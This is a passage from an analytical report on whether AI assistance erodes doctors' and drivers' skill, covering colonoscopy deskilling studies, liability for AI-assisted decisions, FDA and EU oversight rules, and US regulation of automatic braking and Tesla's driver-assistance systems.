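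The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower detection, but the share of men rose, which would raise it. Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 eligible colonoscopies after the software arrived, compared with 795 before. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which would help to show whether they hurried. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season may have affected the results.

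Much of the fall also came from one centre, where the rate dropped from 39.7% to 27.6%. Without it, the overall rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, which could be due to chance. Excluding the centre with the biggest fall is a little unfair, but if its doctors happened to have an unusually good autumn, their rate would have dropped afterwards anyway, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge.

The researchers had answers to some of these objections. They chose a short period so that little else would change, and detection fell in all four centres. In their reply to critics, published alongside a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), they described the study as a source of hypotheses and said that trials must establish whether the effect is real. That seems right, because the study is a good reason to run such trials but weak evidence that AI caused the fall in detection.

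### Lost skill or less effort

Doctors who are used to software could do worse without it because they have lost a skill, never learned it, or try less hard. The Polish doctors had already learned to find adenomas. They averaged only about 39 of the study's AI-assisted examinations each, and it would be surprising if so few erased a skill built up over decades, so reduced effort seems more likely.

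Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible", which describes effort better than skill. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was on, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. The distinction matters because a doctor who has stopped looking hard can start again right away, without the practice needed to regain a lost skill.

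Van de Sande and colleagues suggest a less worrying explanation, which they call skill reallocation. If software reliably spots polyps, doctors may focus less on finding them and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what a growth is. They compare this to using a calculator. The Polish study found no compensating improvement, though it measured few things that could have shown one.

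### Later studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma, in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

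This is only partly reassuring. Allowing for differences between individual doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so they don't exclude a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the software while it was on. If they mostly ignored it, they had little chance to become dependent on it.

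The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using the software altogether, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the software is gone. One would expect this if the problem were a lack of effort.

A Japanese study provides a closer comparison, because its doctors kept switching between rooms with and without AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues tracked these doctors for three years and analysed 4,712 patients. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved even in examinations without the software, while those who started lower neither improved nor declined. However, three more years of experience could have hidden a modest loss of skill. The study covers one hospital, and its team included developers of the software, as the editorial *Long-term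 learning and not deskilling* points out.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noted that doctors in the same study found 31 invasive cancers without the software and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial polyps. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answered that these tumours averaged about 2 centimetres across, so the groups probably differed in ways the matching had missed. This is plausible, since a box around a small polyp is unlikely to make a doctor overlook something that large.

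### When the gain outweighs the loss

Even if the Polish loss is real, a hospital might accept it. Suppose AI adds 8 percentage points to the detection rate when it is on, and its use costs 6 points when it is off. If *f* is the share of examinations with the AI on, the overall change is

8*f* − 6(1 − *f*) = 14*f* − 6

Detection therefore rises only if *f* is greater than 6/14, or about 43%. It would rise in a hospital with the software in every room, but not in one with the software in a third of its rooms.

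The 6-point loss is the Polish estimate, and the 8-point gain is illustrative. The gain is close to the average gap in the trials, but Budzyń and colleagues suspect that gap is partly due to doctors in those trials having already become worse at unassisted examinations. Zhou replies that testing this would require checking who did the unassisted examinations in each trial. If the real gain were 2 points, the AI would have to be on in 75% of examinations to offset the loss. In the Polish centres, detection was below the original rate even with the AI on, so on those figures no amount of use would have raised detection above that rate.

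The calculation also treats every point as equally valuable. Researchers established the link between doctors' detection rates and their patients' cancer risk when doctors worked without AI, and Henry and East argue that a high rate was a sign of careful looking. Finding extra tiny polyps because the software draws a box around them may not protect patients as much. If losing a point through careless looking does twice as much harm as gaining a point from the software does good, the threshold rises to 60%.

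### Doctors who learn with the software

Trainees have more to gain from AI and perhaps more to lose. Altal and colleagues combined five randomised trials of trainees and less experienced doctors, covering 3,158 patients. AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 6.9 percentage points, but there was no difference in the detection of advanced adenomas. In one of the five trials, *Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality*, an expert repeated each examination straight after a trainee. The trainees had missed 25.6% of adenomas with AI and 38.6% without it, although their detection rate was no higher with AI.

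None of the five trials tested the trainees afterwards with the software off. A trainee who waits for the software's box to appear may never learn to search the bowel wall, but would look competent as long as the box appeared.

The only study here that compared doctors after different kinds of training is evidence against skill erosion. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) covers the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies that each of six Polish doctors performed after training. The three who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the other three. They also took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, perhaps because they had learned to look slowly in response to frequent alerts.

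Such learning would be encouraging, but six doctors is a very small sample. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so one talented doctor could account for much of a five-point gap, however many patients the study included. In Norway, the inexperienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Afterwards it was 36.3%, but this was about the same as their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for which doctors did the examinations. The doctors did better with the software but learned little from it, though several did fewer than 30 examinations in the final phase.

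### Drivers' unaided skill

Driving skill is harder to judge from the evidence above. The field trials recorded what people did while the car was steering, and the crash studies compared cars. Neither shows how well someone drives by hand after a year of lane centring. Slow takeovers are poor evidence of lost skill, because even an excellent driver reacts late after looking at a phone.

Budzyń and colleagues point to aviation, where heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. Drivers probably get more practice than those pilots. Even owners who use General Motors' Super Cruise steer for most of their miles on average, so ordinary steering is unlikely to fade quickly. Skills that drivers use less often, such as parking without a camera, seem more vulnerable, and people who learn in a car that always helps may never acquire them. Losing the ability to park unaided is mostly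 an inconvenience, but a driver who never learned to search a fast road for hazards would supervise a Level 2 car poorly.

### Practising without the software

The usual proposal for preserving skill is regular practice with the AI off. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule this practice, in routine work or in simulation, and to track each team's results with and without AI separately.

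Switching the software off at times may not be enough to preserve doctors' skill. In the Polish study, doctors worked without AI in 47% of their examinations after it was introduced, far more practice than most hospitals would schedule, and their detection still declined. If AI caused the decline, that practice did not prevent it. Practice may work better with feedback. The software could run silently and, at the end of each stretch of bowel, show the doctor what it had marked while there was still time to go back. Patients would lose little this way, whereas ordinary AI-off days deprive them of whatever benefit the software brings.

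Tracking results is sensible but slow. A hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations from before the software was introduced and 820 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. One doctor would take about five years to complete each set at the rate the Polish doctors performed eligible examinations before the software arrived. Hospitals could spot a decline across a department much sooner than in any individual.

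### A trial that could separate the explanations

A better study would randomly assign doctors, rather than days or patients, to work with or without AI for a year. Everyone would then work without it for several months. Both groups would face the same seasons, waiting lists and workload, so if performance fell only among the doctors who had used AI, the fall would be hard to attribute to anything else. The researchers would also record withdrawal times and eye movements.

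If the doctors returned to their old detection rate within days of learning that no help was coming, that would suggest they had been trying less hard, whereas needing hundreds of examinations would suggest they had lost skill. The researchers could test effort more directly by telling doctors on randomly chosen days that software would check the video afterwards. Doctors who found more adenomas on those days would evidently still have the skill.

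Trainees need a separate trial, because they have no earlier performance to return to. Altal and colleagues propose assigning them to learn with or without AI and then testing both groups during a period without it, including on flat growths that are hard to see. A hospital could also train a third group to search each section of bowel before the software shows its marks. If that group did best unaided, when trainees see the marks would matter more than whether they train with AI.

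## Who is responsible when assistance fails, and what regulators require

A doctor who has stopped searching carefully for polyps, or a driver who has stopped watching the road, is usually still responsible for what the machine misses. People disagree about whether this is fair and whether it makes anyone safer.

### Whether a named person should answer for each decision

Parsons and Rodman want a clinician to own every decision, and much of the case for their view is that responsibility is otherwise hard to assign. Suppose an AI discharges a patient who is having a heart attack. The fault might lie with the developer of the model, the company that built a product on it, the hospital that chose the settings or the nurse who entered the symptoms, and each can blame the others. If one doctor had to approve the discharge, the family would know whom to ask. That doctor would also have good reason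 to check the AI's decision carefully, because they could refuse the discharge and could lose their licence over a mistake.

Mello objects that the doctor may have had no realistic chance of catching the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The human operator absorbs blame that might otherwise fall on the company, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

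Blame prevents accidents only if it changes what somebody does. In Victor's test-track experiment, 28% of the drivers hit an obstacle while looking at it, and the threat of prosecution would probably not have prevented those crashes. Ford, however, could change its software so that a glance of a fifth of a second no longer resets its monitoring system. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The manufacturer is often in that position when a person's attention lapses while using a machine that is nearly always right.

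The manufacturer isn't always responsible. The driver in Philadelphia had been drinking and could have taken a taxi, which would have cost less than any change to BlueCruise. If companies paid for all harm, users would have less reason to take care. It seems sensible to hold users responsible for what they can control, such as drinking and phone use, and manufacturers responsible for user lapses they could have predicted. Courts and regulators do not yet do this consistently.

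### When the FDA relies on the doctor to check

American law exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device, on the theory that a doctor can check it. The exemption dates from a 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from January, explains the four conditions that software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
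2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single laboratory results or published guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Programs that read mammograms or mark polyps are medical devices. A program that suggests diagnoses to a doctor from symptoms and laboratory values can be exempt, but one that gives the same advice directly to patients cannot.

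To allow independent review, the FDA recommends that companies explain in plain language what data the software needs, how they developed and tested it, and how well it works for different groups of patients. The software should also point out anything missing from the patient's record. These measures would help a careful doctor, but the legal condition depends on what the company intends the doctor to be able to do, and the FDA says only that developers "may need" to test usability in some cases. The physicians in Chanda's experiment could read the passages behind each answer, yet they accepted most of the wrong answers whose citations seemed to support them. A product could satisfy the legal condition even if its users caught errors no more often than those physicians did.

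The FDA does not exempt software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from regulation, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review its reasons. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test may escape regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is regulated as a device. The FDA also cites automation bias, which it says increases when people must act urgently. The evidence for that is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure did not make pathologists give in to wrong advice more often. The rule makes sense even if urgency does not increase automation bias, because a doctor with no time to check the advice cannot protect the patient from its errors.

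The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the January revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". But *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

The FDA still regards software that gives a single specific answer as a device, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This change could matter a good deal for LLMs, because a program could then name one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". National Law Review notes that the FDA has not explained how it will judge whether only one option was appropriate. Until it does, the software's developer will largely make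 that judgement. A single confident answer is also the format most likely to anchor a doctor, because it offers no alternatives to consider.

### What Europe requires of human oversight

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

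Awareness is a weak safeguard. The doctors in Qazi's first trial had all been trained to evaluate AI critically, and those who received flawed recommendations still did clearly worse. If the law requires only a warning in the manual, it will change very little.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Inspectors using a checklist would confirm that the software has an override button, while those running an experiment would plant errors and count how many the radiologists catch. The experiment is more informative, and it need not be enormous, since Dratsch and colleagues found very large effects with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms.

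Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. It was due to apply from August 2027, but in July 2026 the EU postponed it through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the high-risk rules now take effect on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that most medical AI will count as high-risk because it already needs an outside body to assess it.

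The requirement may be narrowed before it takes effect. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making medical device law the main framework, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. The July law also softened a general training duty, so companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure it.

Cars fall almost entirely outside these provisions. The Act lists vehicle approval law in a separate part of an annex, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few articles, which do not include Article 14, apply to products in that part. European drivers depend on vehicle rules instead.

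### Malpractice when a doctor follows or overrides AI

In an American malpractice case, the court generally asks whether the doctor gave the care that a reasonably competent colleague would have given and, if not, whether that failure harmed the patient. Advice from an AI does not change that test. A doctor cannot escape liability for following a bad recommendation merely by blaming the software, and may have to explain to a jury why they overrode a correct warning in the patient's record.

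A doctor might therefore be held liable whether they accept or reject an AI's advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 American adults judged doctors as jurors would. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants were more lenient towards doctors who accepted the advice than towards those who rejected it. When it recommended an unusual treatment, doctors gained no similar advantage by rejecting the advice and providing standard care. The participants read short scenarios and heard no lawyers or expert witnesses, so the results are only a rough guide to how real juries would decide.

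The standard of care can also change. Once most radiologists use a program that reliably finds small tumours, a patient could argue that reading the scan without it was negligent. Doctors would then have a legal reason to use the software and a further reason to defer to it, even when it is wrong.

Patients can also sue the company, but American product law developed around physical products such as drugs and pacemakers. A manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, which shifts the dispute back to the doctor's conduct. By contrast, a new EU product liability directive expressly covers software and makes some claims easier to prove. It is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

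### Medical AI that acts without a doctor

Regulators have allowed a few programs to work without a doctor's review. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Its result indicates whether a primary care clinic should refer the patient to a specialist. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the other patients. The company accepted liability for the program's diagnoses, an arrangement the AMA favours for autonomous AI.

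A second program, ChestLink, received European certification in 2022 to report chest X-rays that show nothing abnormal. It leaves the rest to radiologists, which makes it a working example of case allocation.

Utah's pilot, which began in January 2026, goes further because the software, made by Doctronic, authorises treatment by renewing routine prescriptions. Under the plan, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software acts alone, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance for it. All three programs have narrow tasks, and at least two of the companies agreed to take responsibility for mistakes. Both conditions would be harder to meet for a general chatbot that offers a diagnosis for anything.

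### The American braking standard and its delay

The strictest American rule for cars covers automatic emergency braking, the system with the best safety record. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, completed in 2024, requires collision warning and automatic braking on new vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds. Nearly all new cars already have some form of both, but the industry's voluntary agreement covered only low speeds, and the vast majority of deaths and injuries in these crashes happen above 25 mph.

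The software must operate at up to 90 mph for vehicles ahead and 45 mph for pedestrians, but the car has to avoid a collision altogether only at lower speeds. In the tests that NHTSA proposed in 2023, most of which it kept, the car must not touch the vehicle ahead at up to 50 mph if the driver does nothing, or at up to 62 mph if the driver also brakes. It must also stop for a dummy pedestrian in the dark. Carmakers may not fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off. Drivers of the two Fords that the NTSB investigated could turn the system off.

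The standard is due to take effect in September 2029. On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed moving the date for large carmakers to September 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, early tests on 2025 models found that current systems have trouble avoiding collisions consistently at high speed and in low light. "The technology has not progressed as much as expected," said NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts the change. A court challenge to the whole standard also remains pending. It was on hold in the spring, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

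Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the move "an unnecessary delay" in a statement that Perez quotes in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026). The group found it especially odd that the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking.

In 2024 NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives a year and cost carmakers about $354 million a year. At that rate, a two-year delay could lead to more than 700 additional deaths. The number would be lower if many models met the standard early, as NHTSA expected, and lower still if carmakers cannot yet build systems that pass.

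False alarms are the more serious argument for waiting. A system tuned to stop for every dark shape at 62 mph may brake hard for a shadow, and the agency has asked for data on this. The agency's own experience is fairly reassuring. *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (Reuters, 2026) reports that it closed the investigation in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. But those cars did not have to meet the new standard, and more sensitive systems could perform worse.

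### Rules for cars that steer themselves

The United States has no federal performance standard for Level 2 systems. A carmaker can sell hands-free steering without showing that the system can detect a stopped lorry or that its camera can detect a driver reading a phone.

In letters dated 14 April 2026, following its report on the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road and can tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight. New Level 2 cars would also have to record when the system was available, when it was on and what alerts it gave, and notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. The NTSB also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum speeds for these systems.

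The NTSB can only make recommendations, and it has had little success getting the Department of Transportation to adopt them. In 2017 it asked regulators to make companies report crashes and the miles that cars travel with automation on. It has now closed that request and marked the response unacceptable. In its three new recommendations to NHTSA, the NTSB doesn't ask for mileage, which outsiders would need to calculate a crash rate.

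Other countries have gone further. R171, a United Nations regulation on driver control assistance systems, has been in force since 2024 for countries that choose to apply it. It requires Level 2 systems to monitor whether the driver is engaged, warn a driver who is not, and stop the car if the driver does not respond. Authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale, and manufacturers must report safety problems afterwards. The regulation also restricts marketing that exaggerates what the car can do.

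Regulators may approve a system before sale without making their review public. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the Dutch authority's file on its approval of Tesla's system is sealed. So outsiders cannot check how much weight the authority gave to Tesla's disputed safety statistics.

China tightened its rules after a Xiaomi car crashed in March 2025, killing three people. The driver had taken over from the assistance system seconds earlier. The next month, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop exaggerating what these systems can do in their advertisements. In September 2025 it published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, which would require performance tests and monitoring of the driver's hands and eyes for new models from 2027. The draft is close to what the NTSB wants in America.

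### The investigations of Tesla

American regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas, after complaints, crash reports and news stories about cars that broke traffic laws, for example by driving through red lights (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). In December it asked Tesla for information and said it would assess how well Full Self Driving detects traffic signals, signs and lane markings (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). According to Electrek, the investigation concerns 58 incidents. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the investigation was still open in April 2026, after a series of meetings between NHTSA and Tesla.

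A separate investigation into what FSD does when glare, fog or dust blocks the cameras' view has advanced further. NHTSA has linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which typically comes before a recall, and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles. A third inquiry concerns whether Tesla reports crashes properly.

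This approach can remove a dangerous feature, but it is slow. The agency opened the visibility investigation in October 2024 and took 17 months to reach the stage before a recall. Tesla can change the software in the meantime, so investigators may be studying a version that few customers still use.

Carmakers have to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on, but the public sees little of what they report. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash on a New Jersey highway that killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. Tesla's report confirmed that a driver assistance system was on, but the company had the details redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports the same problem in November.

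Those records do not show that the software caused any of the deaths. In Katy, Texas, the system was also on, but the driver had floored the accelerator. Because of redactions, the public cannot tell such a case from a real system failure, which is bad for Tesla's critics and sometimes for Tesla.

### The Florida verdict

In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

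The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla blamed McGee, who admitted he had not been watching the road. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. McGee had already settled with the victims. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

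The division of fault is a reasonable attempt to hold both parties responsible for what they controlled. McGee could have left the phone on the floor, and Tesla could have limited Autopilot to suitable roads. The punitive damages matter more to Tesla, however, because without them it would have paid a third of the compensation for one crash, which gives a company of its size little incentive to redesign a product.

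The verdict doesn't bind other juries. Two California juries had cleared Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023, and a jury might find for or against the company in a case like the one in Katy.

### Medicine and cars compared

The table shows the main differences in the United States.

| | Medical AI | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before sale | The FDA authorises devices; exempt decision support needs no authorisation | Carmakers certify that they meet federal standards; none covers Level 2 performance |
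| Reporting failures | Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused | Carmakers must report certain crashes with Level 2 on, but can have details redacted |
| Who usually pays first | The doctor's or hospital's insurer | The driver's insurer |

Medicine has stricter controls before sale, at least for software that reads images. But regulators often authorise a device because it is similar to an earlier one and reads stored scans accurately, and neither shows whether doctors will catch its mistakes. Car regulation has the same gap. A braking test on a track measures only the machine, which is appropriate for a system that acts without the driver but would reveal little about how a driver and a hands-free system perform together.

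Failures of AI assistance are easier to detect in driving than in medicine. A crash leaves wreckage, a police report and usually a recording of what the car was doing. If a radiologist misses a tumour because the software did not mark it, the patient may learn of the cancer two years later, and nobody may check what the software showed. Hospitals could record each AI recommendation and the doctor's response, much as the NTSB wants cars to record alerts. Without such records, a duty to report failures covers only the few that somebody notices.

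The rules on who pays for harm also affect which products companies build. Waymo has no driver to blame when one of its taxis crashes, and the maker of IDx-DR has no doctor to share the blame for a missed case of eye disease. A company that sells Level 2 steering or diagnostic advice can leave most of that risk with the driver or doctor. It therefore has a financial reason to keep a person nominally in charge, even when that person no longer makes the product safer.
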